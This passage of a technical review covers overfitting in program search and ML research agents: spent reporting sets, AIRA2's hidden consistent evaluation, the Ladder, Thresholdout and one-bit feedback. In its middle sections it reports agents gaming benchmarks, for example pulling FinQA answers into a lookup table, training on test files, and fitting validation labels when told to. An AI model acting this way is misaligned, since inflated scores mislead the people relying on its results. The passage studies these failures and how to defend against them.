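### Disappointing results and spent reporting sets

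Suppose the winner scores 76% on the selection set and 71% on the reporting set. Some decline is expected because the selection score is inflated. The difference between scores on two separate sets of 200 workloads also has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a 5-point drop doesn't mean anything went wrong. The operator should publish 71%. Trying the runner-up in hope of a higher score would turn the reporting set into a second selection set.

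Analysing a failure afterwards does no harm if the published result stays the same. In *MLRC-BENCH*, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7 on a task about making a model forget data. The baseline scores 0 on this scale and the best human solution scores 100. That result lowered the agent's average over seven tasks to −5.2. Zhang and colleagues kept it in the average and traced the failure to a method that treated forgetting unwanted data and preserving useful knowledge as separate goals.

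After their searches, Kitharidis and colleagues found that 22 of the 1,020 final programs violated instructions in the prompt, for example by combining too many models. They kept these programs in the main analysis, then repeated it without them, and the conclusions did not change.

A reporting set is no longer held out once someone who can still change the program or the search has seen a score from it. If the operator sees 71%, redesigns the search and scores the new winner on the same 200 workloads, the second score is not an independent test, because the first may have influenced the redesign and the operator will probably publish the second only if it is higher. Even if the redesign had no real effect, the better of two results would be about 1.8 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 5 points too high, assuming independent errors. If the operator also studied the failing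 workloads, the bias could be larger, and no simple formula gives its size.

Any search run after the reporting results have been seen therefore needs a new reporting set. The old set can join the design set, where its labels are still useful. A computing cluster produces new workloads every day, and labelling another 200 may take few resources compared with a search. Operators who expect several rounds of redesign can also reserve more than one reporting set at the start, but each will be smaller and give estimates with a larger standard error.

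When new data are unavailable, the operator should disclose how many searches came before, what anyone saw of the reporting set, and what changed as a result. Kitharidis and colleagues disclose a milder overlap, in which they chose their language models and search settings partly by validation scores on three of the 68 benchmark tasks. Readers can judge that this overlap is unlikely to change the overall result, and a second average over the other 65 tasks would remove the doubt.

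An operator can score several programs on one reporting set without compromising it, provided they froze all the programs beforehand and publish every score. The baseline and the winner can therefore share a set, as can the final programs of several planned searches. If the operator then uses the highest score as the headline result, that score is biased upward because it was picked as the best of several.

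## Hidden and fixed evaluation in machine learning research agents

Splitting the data protects a published score only if the operator controls the evaluator. Many machine learning research agents write their own evaluation code, so the program that a search improves also produces the score that guides the search. Most of the evidence on the harm this causes comes from *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which collected 75 past Kaggle competitions and cut a new test set for each from the public training data. An agent usually works on a competition for 24 hours, and its test score then determines whether it would have won a medal on the human leaderboard.

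### Better solutions that the agents did not submit

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found that agents often built a better solution than the one they submitted. The researchers ran four agents on 22 of the easier competitions. Each agent used validation scores to guide its search and submitted the solution that scored highest. Toledo and colleagues then replaced validation scores with test scores, first only for the final choice and then for the whole search.

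| Agent's search method | Rise in medal rate with test scores throughout | Share of that rise from the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which sometimes explores weaker branches | 9.4 points | all |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 points | all |
| Greedy search, which always revises the best solution so far | 15 points | more than 60% |
| Greedy search with the prompts of AIDE, an older agent | 16.6 points | more than 60% |

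Using test scores instead of validation scores only to choose the final solution raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, more than the 8 points by which the paper's best new agent beat the previous record. For two of the agents, also using test scores during the search gave no further benefit, so these agents had found good solutions using validation scores but failed to pick the best one.

This experiment is only a diagnostic, because choosing by test score turns the reporting set into a selection set. The highest of many test scores is also partly due to luck, as it was for the 16 equally good heuristics, so the 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could have recovered from the same searches.

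Some agents submitted to MLE-bench's leaderboard have used test scores, and entrants now declare that their software gave the agent no signals from the test set. The GitHub user warlockee (2026) made this declaration when submitting a new agent in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, and noted that a rival, Disarray, had been disqualified for test-set feedback. Disarray had previously led the leaderboard, with medals in 78% of its runs.

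Longer searches made the problem worse. When Toledo and colleagues extended their runs to 90 hours, with ten runs per competition, the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. A greedy agent's medal rate reached about 53% before it also fell. The agents' validation scores kept climbing while their medal rates fell, which Toledo and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

### Scores that agents compute for themselves

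The search in those runs also treated validation scores as comparable when they could come from different splits and evaluation procedures. The agents' prompts called for five-fold cross-validation, but each solution came with its own evaluation code, and a separate language model read the score from that code's output.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier study, describe an agent that gave itself a perfect score by accident. The task was to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, the best possible value, whatever the predictions were. A search that relies on this score will keep the solution as its best indefinitely, however poor the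 model is.

When the split changes during a search, one solution can beat another because it was scored on easier rows. This error is less dramatic, and scoring both solutions on the same rows cancels it out.

Full cross-validation avoids most of this problem because it tests every solution on every training row. An agent that uses a single split doesn't get that protection. It may also choose features using the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaks information from the validation rows into the model.

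### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta tried to remove these faults in AIRA2, the agent with eight parallel workers described earlier. They call their method Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, the researchers randomly divide the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for selection. Every candidate in every run uses the same split.
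2. The agents receive the labels for the training data only.
3. When an agent submits a solution, the controller runs it in a separate container that mirrors the agent's own environment, and scores it on the search data.
4. The agent sees this score but not the labels behind it. The controller uses the score to choose parents for later solutions.
5. When the search ends, the software picks the solution with the best score on the selection data.
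6. MLE-bench scores that solution on the test set.

The software scores every solution on the search, selection and test data at the same time. It withholds the test scores from the agents and the controller, and doesn't use the selection scores until the search is over. The separation therefore depends on access controls rather than on when the scores are computed.

The protocol requires someone to prepare the extra splits for each competition, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that agents could do this themselves. The agents also lose a fifth of their labelled training data, and AIRA2 does not retrain the winner on the full set before submitting it.

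### What the protocol gained

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the benefit by running AIRA2 with and without the protocol on 30 MLE-bench competitions, planning three runs of each. Without the protocol, the agents chose their own validation procedure and reported their own scores, as in the earlier study. The main measure was percentile rank, the percentage of other leaderboard entries that the submission would have beaten.

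| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference between these figures | Gain stated in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 | none given |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 | 18.4 |

The last two columns should agree, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ, but unequal numbers of runs may be the reason. The medal rates with the protocol match whole numbers of medals out of 90 runs, or three per competition, while those without it match whole numbers out of 101. If some competitions had extra runs, a plain average over runs would give them more weight, while averaging within each competition first would not. Either way, the gain is large. At both 24 and 72 hours, the difference between the table's figures has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the two groups of runs are treated as independent.

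The protocol also helped AIRA2 keep improving with more time. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2 gained another 4.2 points with the protocol, while its rank without it fell by half a point, which is far too small to distinguish from no change. This ablation is evidence that self-reported scores stop a search from improving, and weaker evidence that they make it steadily worse.

Most of the benefit may have come from avoiding poor submissions. At 24 hours, the protocol raised the share of runs with any medal from 46.5% to 57.8%, but raised the share with a gold medal only from 30.7% to 32.2%. An occasional false score like the 0.0 above would produce this pattern, because it ruins some runs without affecting the others. The evidence is weak, since each of these differences has a standard error of about 7 points.

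Even with the protocol, AIRA2 did not always submit its best solution. Choosing by test score would have raised its percentile rank by about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. This can't be compared directly with the earlier gap of 9 to 13 points, which was in medal rates for other agents on an easier set of competitions. Part of the 4 points is also luck on the test data, so the room for improvement is probably smaller.

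### Noise or overfitting

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work was evaluation noise. To test this, they chose AIRA2's final solution using its score on the search data, which had guided the whole run, instead of its score on the unseen selection data. The solutions chosen this way kept improving on the test set as the run went on, whereas overfitting to the search data should have made them worse. They were also almost as good as those chosen on the unseen data.

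The results at three hours also favour this explanation. If the damage came from many rounds of adaptation to the same data, the protocol's advantage should start small and grow, but it was already 16.5 points at this first measurement. However, three hours on eight GPUs is as much computing as a day on one, so the agents had time to adapt somewhat.

Hu and Tang's small comparison of prompt-rewriting loops supports the same conclusion. The loops that reused one design set improved more than those that drew new data every round. A fixed set has its own quirks, but they are the same for every candidate.

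The argument is weaker as an explanation of what went wrong in the earlier agents. AIRA2's agents could not see the labels in the search data, so they could not memorize them directly. The earlier agents could read all their validation labels and could, for example, tune an ensemble's weights to fit those particular rows. They may therefore have overfit to visible labels even though AIRA2's agents did not overfit much to hidden ones.

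The ablation can't settle this, because it changed at least four things at once:

| Part of the evaluation | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the score | the agent's own code | the controller, in a separate container |
| Data behind the score | whatever split the agent uses | the same 10% for every candidate |
| Validation labels | visible to the agent | hidden |
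| Data for the final choice | the data behind the self-reported scores | a separate 10% |

Only the last change was tested separately, and it made little difference. Most of the 15 to 20 points must therefore have come from the other three, but nobody knows how much each contributed. Running AIRA2 with the same fixed external scoring but letting the agents see the labels would show how much hiding them matters. Hiding the labels but scoring every solution on a new split would isolate the effect of consistency.

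Indirect evidence suggests that small samples were not the main problem with the self-reported scores. Proper cross-validation uses the whole training set, whereas AIRA2's search score uses only a tenth of the labelled data, so the self-reported scores should have been more accurate if sampling error were the only problem. Since the fixed 10% gave much better results, bugs, shortcuts and inconsistent procedures probably distorted the self-reported scores more than small samples did.

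No independent group appears to have repeated the ablation. The closest later result is from *ScienceFlow* (2026), by Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which won medals in 70.2% of runs on all 75 competitions, 4.9 points above the best earlier result it cites. ScienceFlow chooses its final solution by the same validation signal that guides its search. An agent can evidently do very well without a separate selection set, which fits AIRA2's finding, but the result doesn't show whether ScienceFlow would have done better with one.

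A benchmark from Bespoke Labs could give more direct evidence. An agent can submit any number of solutions over 24 hours, and after each one it sees only a validation score and the time remaining. The benchmark also records hidden test scores. Comparing the two scores over a run would show whether repeated submissions make the validation score a less accurate measure of real performance when the scoring code stays the same.

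### Why the search score still can't be published

AIRA2's search data was almost as good as unseen data for choosing a solution. But the chosen solution's search score still overestimates its performance, even if the solution is good, because that score is the highest of many.

For example, suppose a search ends with 100 equally good models, any two of which disagree on 10% of rows. The highest accuracy measured on the search set will exceed that model's true accuracy by about 4 points on average if the set has 200 rows, and by about 0.8 points if it has 5,000. Because the models are equally good, choosing on a separate set would not find a better one, so a comparison like AIRA2's would show no difference. These figures leave out any adaptation to the search data, which could make the inflation larger.

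Even 0.8 points can matter on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues list three competitions in which the top score is barely higher than the median, so a slightly inflated score could make an average model look like a medal winner. The percentile ranks in the AIRA2 study avoid this problem because they all come from the test set. For the same reason, they measure how good the chosen solutions were, but not how far the search scores exceeded the solutions' true performance.

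The finding may also not hold for longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that their result "is not to say that true overfitting will not be a problem" as agents get more compute. AIRA2 trains whole models, and a single experiment can take hours, which limits how many scores it can collect in three days. A loop that tests short prompts or heuristics can make thousands of queries in that time, often on much less data. A separate selection set takes few resources by comparison and gives some protection if a longer search begins to overfit.

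### Labels that agents can find elsewhere

Hiding labels inside the evaluator doesn't help if the agent can get them from another source. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read the solutions' code and found that only six of the 11 were clean.

On FinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, extracted the answers and put them in a lookup table. It scored 100%, compared with a previous best of 78%. On a pronoun-resolution task, all three record-beating runs trained on a public file that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. In other cases, the agent used a pretrained model whose training data probably included the benchmark, or one already trained on a nearly identical task. External scoring could not detect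 any of this, because the submitted predictions were correct.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the files MLE-bench gives to agents reveal test labels or make a near-perfect score trivial to get. Three of the affected competitions are among the 30 in the AIRA2 study. AIRA2 reached only the 9th percentile after 72 hours in the one on locating smartphones, so it didn't exploit the leak there. It reached the 99th in the one on finding structures in kidney images, but it's unclear from the rank alone whether that came from a good model or from the leaked files.

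Cutting off internet access would have prevented the FinQA lookup, but it would also have blocked the pretrained models and software packages that many legitimate solutions download. An operator can instead provide an approved collection of models and packages, and read the winning code before publishing its score.

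## Limiting what the search can learn from each score

Scores carry information about the labels even when an agent can't see or look them up. An operator who wants to check programs repeatedly on the same data can reduce how much each score reveals. A program that depends on a data set through only a few bits of information can't fit that data closely.

### Few bits, small error

Suppose everything a search learns from a data set fits in one message, and there are only M possible messages. Each message would lead the search to one particular program, if its random seeds and other data stay the same. At most M programs could therefore come out, and that list exists before anyone opens the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program on the list has a measured accuracy on n independent instances that differs from its true accuracy by no more than

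√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

The proof takes two lines:

1. Each program on the list is independent of the data, so the chance that its score is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n).
2. The chance that any of the M scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2M exp(−2ε²n), and setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

This is the earlier bound for programs fixed in advance, except that M counts the programs a search could have returned instead of those it tested. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used it to show that short answers keep later analyses honest. A message of b bits has 2^b possible values, which gives these limits at 95% probability:

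| Bits learned from the data | 200 instances | 1,000 instances | 5,000 instances | 50,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 points | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 59.0 | 26.4 | 8.3 |

To guarantee an error of at most 5 points, the operator needs about 740 instances, plus another 140 for every bit of information the scores reveal to the search. These numbers assume the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

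### The Ladder

Contestants in a machine learning competition can submit hundreds of programs and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep such a leaderboard accurate. It has one setting, the step size η, and works as follows:

1. The evaluator computes the new program's accuracy on the hidden data.
2. If this beats the displayed best score by more than η, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it.
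3. Otherwise the display stays the same, and the contestant learns only that the program was not clearly better.

With a step of 10 points, the displayed score can change at most about 11 times. A list of when it changed, and to what, is enough to reconstruct everything the contestant saw. Few such lists are possible, so the finite-description bound applies even though each program may depend on all the earlier answers.

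Blum and Hardt prove that, after k submissions scored on n held-out examples, the displayed score is within (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than (log k/n)^(1/2), even for programs fixed in advance. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed with the usual square root.

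The guarantee is weak on small sets. For 1,000 submissions, the explicit formula with the best choice of η allows an error of 63 points on 200 instances, 36 on 1,000 and 20 on 5,000. The Ladder also hides small gains. If a search improves a heuristic by one point at a time, the displayed score won't change until the gains add up to more than the step. A search like FunSearch, which favours high scorers as parents, would get no scores for the programs that failed to set a record.

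The method does better in practice than the formula suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference in score between the new program and the current best. When they attacked it with the voting procedure described earlier, adapted to exploit the Ladder, the displayed score on 4,000 labels was only slightly biased. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 3,600 instances behind the public leaderboard. The top ten hardly changed, so the restriction did little harm to honest contestants. The ordinary leaderboard was already accurate, so the method had little overfitting to prevent in that competition.

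### Several searches or several criteria

The Ladder's guarantee assumes one contestant and one measure of success. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a contestant with M accounts, each of which displays its own best score. The data needed for a given error grows in proportion to M, so an operator who runs eight searches against one hidden set should expect to need about eight times as many instances for the same guarantee.

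Scoring programs on several criteria can require more data than scoring them on one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards where users can choose how to weight criteria such as accuracy on different tasks. A program that sets no record on the average may still set one under another weighting, so the leaderboard can release information much more often. For a fixed number of criteria, the data needed grows only with log k, as it does for one criterion. But if the number of criteria grows like log k, the data needed in the worst case grows like √k, the same as for answering every adaptive query.

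They also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Every submission except the last was a random rule for choosing which of two language models answered each question, and the last combined earlier rules by majority vote. One kind of feedback revealed a submission's average score only if it set a new record. The other revealed a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

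| Feedback | Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | Attacks that ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| New records on the average | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Task scores of unbeaten submissions | 8.4 points | 95% |

These attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same damage. The result still matters for program search because many loops use several criteria. For example, GEPA keeps any prompt that scores best on at least one instance, which reveals far more than a single record does.

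### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, the main algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst use one data set freely and protects a second one, the holdout. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each program, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It computes the program's average score on the free data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the score on the free data.
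3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst who doesn't overfit therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout except that the two scores agree. The noise limits how much any single holdout instance can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that this property keeps the answers accurate even when each program depends on earlier answers. The number of programs can grow exponentially with n, as long as only a limited number overfit.

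The constants in the proof make the guarantee useless for small data sets. For example, the theorem requires about 17 million instances to guarantee 1,000 answers accurate to within 10 points, with 95% probability and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose much looser ones for their own experiment.

In that experiment, the labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The analyst had 10,000 training instances, 10,000 holdout instances, and 10,000 variables. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. An ordinary holdout gave this classifier an accuracy of more than 63%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its true accuracy.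 When 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

That threshold would not work for the cluster operator. With 600 design workloads and 200 in the holdout, the difference between the two scores of a heuristic with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points. Even without overfitting, the difference has a 28% chance of exceeding a 4-point threshold, so false alarms would soon use up the budget. A higher threshold would save the budget but miss real overfitting of the same size.

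Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers each question about the holdout with one bit and limits the number of "failed" answers. If m questions produce at most B failures, there are at most about m^B possible sequences of answers. By their count, 5,000 holdout instances and a tolerance of 10 points allow about seven failures in 1,000 questions.

### One bit per query

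Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether research agents can manage on one bit at a time. The agents ran on Claude Opus and worked on eight tasks:

- predicting income from census data
- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- classifying small images (CIFAR-10)
- classifying larger photographs (ImageNet)
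- generating images
- modelling language
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer

In each round, an agent edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it for evaluation on a validation set, which served as the design set. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 instances, or five million tokens for language modelling. The reporting set was a separate holdout of the same size that the agents never saw.

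Bertran and colleagues gave agents either the numerical validation score or a single bit indicating whether the new model had improved on the best so far. They ran each condition three times per task. On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those with full scores, or slightly better. They suggest that the agents mostly chose between strategies that differed enough for one bit to be sufficient.

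The agents also had all the training data and could set part of it aside to compute detailed scores. The experiment therefore shows that a search can work without detailed scores from the protected set, but not that it can work without any detailed scores. A practical design for the cluster operator would give the search full feedback on one set of workloads and one-bit answers on another.

One-bit feedback also gives a better guarantee. The method has no step size, so any improvement counts, however small. Instead, the operator fixes two limits in advance: the number of queries, T, and the number of improvements after which the search must stop, K. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the j-th improvement, the agent's whole knowledge of the validation set consists of when the other j − 1 improvements happened, and the number of possibilities is

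N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

Putting this number into the finite-description bound gives the margin of error at the j-th improvement:

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n))

Here δ_j is the j-th improvement's share of the total allowed chance of failure. With n = 5,000, T = 50, K = 7 and a total failure chance of 5% split equally among the improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement. By the seventh, there are about 14 million possible histories (24 bits), and the margin is 4.7 points. All seven margins hold at once with 95% probability.

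By comparison, 49 full scores on the same 5,000 instances could convey about 600 bits, and the guaranteed margin for the fiftieth program would be about 20 points. Splitting the data into 50 fresh sets of 100 instances, one for each query, would also give a margin of about 20 points. One-bit feedback is therefore by far the best of the three if the operator needs a guarantee. But its margin is still wide on very small sets. With the same limits, the margin at the seventh improvement would be 23 points on 200 workloads and 83 points on 16.

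For accuracy scores far from 50%, Bertran and colleagues use an inequality that gives narrower margins. The table shows both margins for the final model on each of the five classification tasks.

| Task | Validation instances | Final accuracy | Basic margin | Sharper margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
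| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, and always by less than the margin. The margins are valid only if the operator sets both limits before the search, because the proof does not hold for limits chosen afterwards to fit what happened.

### Can a fresh agent reproduce the result?

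Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information the winning strategies contained. An agent first searched with full numerical scores. Each time it reached a new best, which they call a checkpoint, they ran the following test:

1. A second agent read the search logs and the best training script, and wrote a prompt describing the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.
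2. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, some starter code and the training data. It had no access to the validation set, the original script or the logs, and its instructions ruled out any tuning.
3. The researchers' software scored the reproducer's model on the validation set and the holdout.

The reproducer could learn about the validation set only through the prompt. A typical prompt named a standard language model, an optimiser, a learning rate and a batch size. One strategy for language modelling had about 30 non-default choices. It performed about as well when compressed to 16 tokens, but much worse at eight.

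With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer's validation result was at most 5% worse than the original in relative terms at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the prompt to 64 tokens left the total at 38.

The 5% criterion is generous. As a control, Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank prompt, and these reproducers reached 91.1% holdout accuracy on film reviews. The one-bit searches on that task ended at 94.3%. If the searches with full scores ended at about the same level, a reproducer that had learned nothing from the search could have passed. The same is true of the census task, where blank prompts reached 79.2% and the one-bit searches ended at 81.9%. These two tasks supplied eight of the 41 checkpoints. A pass on gene expression is better evidence, because blank prompts reached only 61.8% and the search ended at about 75%.

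### Agents told to exploit the validation set

If a high score comes from peculiarities of the validation set, a reproducer that never sees the set should lose the advantage. To test this, Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and labels and told them that their only objective was to maximise the validation score. They shrank the validation sets on five of the eight tasks, to as few as 200 instances for CIFAR-10, and added wrong labels on two.

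The agents soon began training on the validation data, for example by mixing it into the training set or fine-tuning on it at the end. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. Bertran and colleagues then wrote prompts of up to 128 tokens and counted a reproduction as failed if the original's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproduction's. All 38 overfitted checkpoints failed to reproduce, as did six of the other 64.

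This is good evidence that the test catches blatant cheating, but the conditions made the cheating easy to catch. The reproducers had no validation data and had instructions to ignore any part of a strategy that used it, so they could not have copied the main exploit. Milder overfitting is harder to detect. If the validation score is 80% and the true accuracy is 77%, for example, the inflation would fall below both thresholds. Scoring the program on an untouched reporting set is simpler and more sensitive, so reproduction is more useful when no such set remains.

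### How much the reproduction test proves

The formal guarantee for a 32-token prompt is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry almost 17 bits. For 5,000 instances, Bertran and colleagues' version of the bound then allows an error of about 20 percentage points. The observed gaps were much smaller, so the support for the reproduction test comes mainly from the experiments.

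The bound is loose partly because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, including nonsense, while real prompts come from a much smaller set of sensible training recipes. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposed a similar measure, which counts how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. For agents, a language model could in principle assign each prompt a probability, and likely prompts would get shorter codes. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build such a measure for prompts that agents write.

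The bound also covers only the reproduced model. If the original scores 80% and the reproduction scores 79%, the original's strategy was probably sound, but the theorem does not bound the original's accuracy on new data. An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the reproduction. The one-bit method avoids this limitation because its margins apply to the model the search found.

Both methods also assume there was no pretraining contamination. Bertran and colleagues point out that their agents improved gradually and that very short prompts failed, which would be surprising if the model already knew the best strategy. They accept that this doesn't prove there was no contamination.

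Evolved programs may also be harder to compress than training recipes. A recipe is short because machine learning has standard names for its parts, so one word can describe a whole optimiser. A scheduling heuristic might instead contain 20 constants that the search tuned to three digits each. Those constants alone could carry about 200 bits, which would raise the guaranteed margin on 5,000 workloads to about 12 points. AlphaEvolve's programs can be hundreds of lines long. The operator could still try the test by describing the heuristic in a few sentences and asking a fresh model to write it without seeing any scores. If the rewritten heuristic performs much worse, the original may have overfitted or the description may have left out something useful, and the operator would need fresh data to find out which.

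### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Researchers had doubts about the worst-case theory before language model agents existed, because popular benchmarks had held up surprisingly well. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets mentioned earlier, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The original test sets had been reused intensively for almost ten years, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

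The best models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If reuse had caused these drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning on the old test sets. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images. The rankings hardly changed, so comparisons between models remained sound despite the reuse, but the published accuracies were still poor predictions of accuracy on newly collected images.

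Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because the site usually splits one pool of test data at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Its closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The one with the most submissions had 35,247, scored on 249,344 public instances, and its public and private scores still agreed closely.

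Averages over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% by public score. Within this group, some competitions had a gap between public and private scores, usually of no more than about a point. Five competitions had larger average gaps. One did not split its data randomly, and the other four had little independent data: one had a public set of only 90 instances, two had private sets of 209 and 100, and the fourth had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test instances as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

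### Why 16 instances behave so differently from 10,000

The data sets differ greatly in size, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the 13 to 20 points of inflation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The table applies the earlier formula to the best of 100 candidates with independent errors and the same true accuracy of 70%.

| Instances | Standard error | Expected inflation | What researchers measured |
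|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 points | 28.8 points | 13 to 20 points in Hu and Tang's loops |
| 256 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 1 to 5 points in the same loops |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 | gaps of 0 to 1.9 points in Bertran and colleagues' one-bit searches, with 5,000 to 50,000 instances |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | as above |

The formula is only a rough guide because real candidates share errors and differ in quality. But sample size alone can explain most of the difference, so the good records of Kaggle and ImageNet are no reason to trust a loop that tunes a prompt on a few dozen examples.

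Even large data sets are vulnerable to some kinds of search. The voting procedure still works on thousands of labels, and a search can also inflate its score far more than ordinary selection would if it builds large ensembles or trains on the validation examples, as Bertran and colleagues' agents did.

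## Stricter rules for accepting a change during the search

An operator can also require more evidence before the loop accepts a change. Under greedy acceptance, the loop keeps any change that raises the score, and it may make this comparison hundreds of times on the same instances. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) describes this as a long series of significance tests with no correction for the number of tests.

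A conventional test accepts a useless change at most 5% of the time, while greedy acceptance keeps about half of such changes, as shown earlier. Ties lower the greedy rate slightly. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a paper on how self-editing agents lose their safeguards, gives this rate as (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance of a tie. If a rewritten heuristic is exactly as good as the incumbent but gives a different result on 10% of 200 workloads, they tie about 9% of the time and the loop accepts the rewrite about 45% of the time.

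The textbook correction divides the 5% among all the tests. Shawn objects that an open-ended run doesn't have a known number of tests, and that each test becomes so strict that it misses real gains.

### Counting wins and losses

McNemar's test uses only the instances that exactly one of the two versions passes. An instance is a win if the candidate passes it and a loss if the incumbent does. If the versions are equally good, each of these instances is like a fair coin flip. The loop accepts the candidate if at least that many wins would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Five wins and no losses would occur by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3%, so the loop accepts the candidate. With five wins and three losses, the chance of at least five wins is 36%, so the loop rejects it.

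PACE turns the same comparison into a betting game. The evaluator starts with a stake of E = 1 and goes through the instances one at a time, skipping those on which the versions agree. After each of the others it updates the stake:

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ is the fraction of the stake bet each time. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the operator will tolerate. If the instances run out first, the loop rejects the candidate.

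If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. This holds however often the stake is checked, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

By default λ is 0.5 and α is 0.05, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins.

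| Losses | Wins needed, McNemar at 5% | Wins needed, PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |

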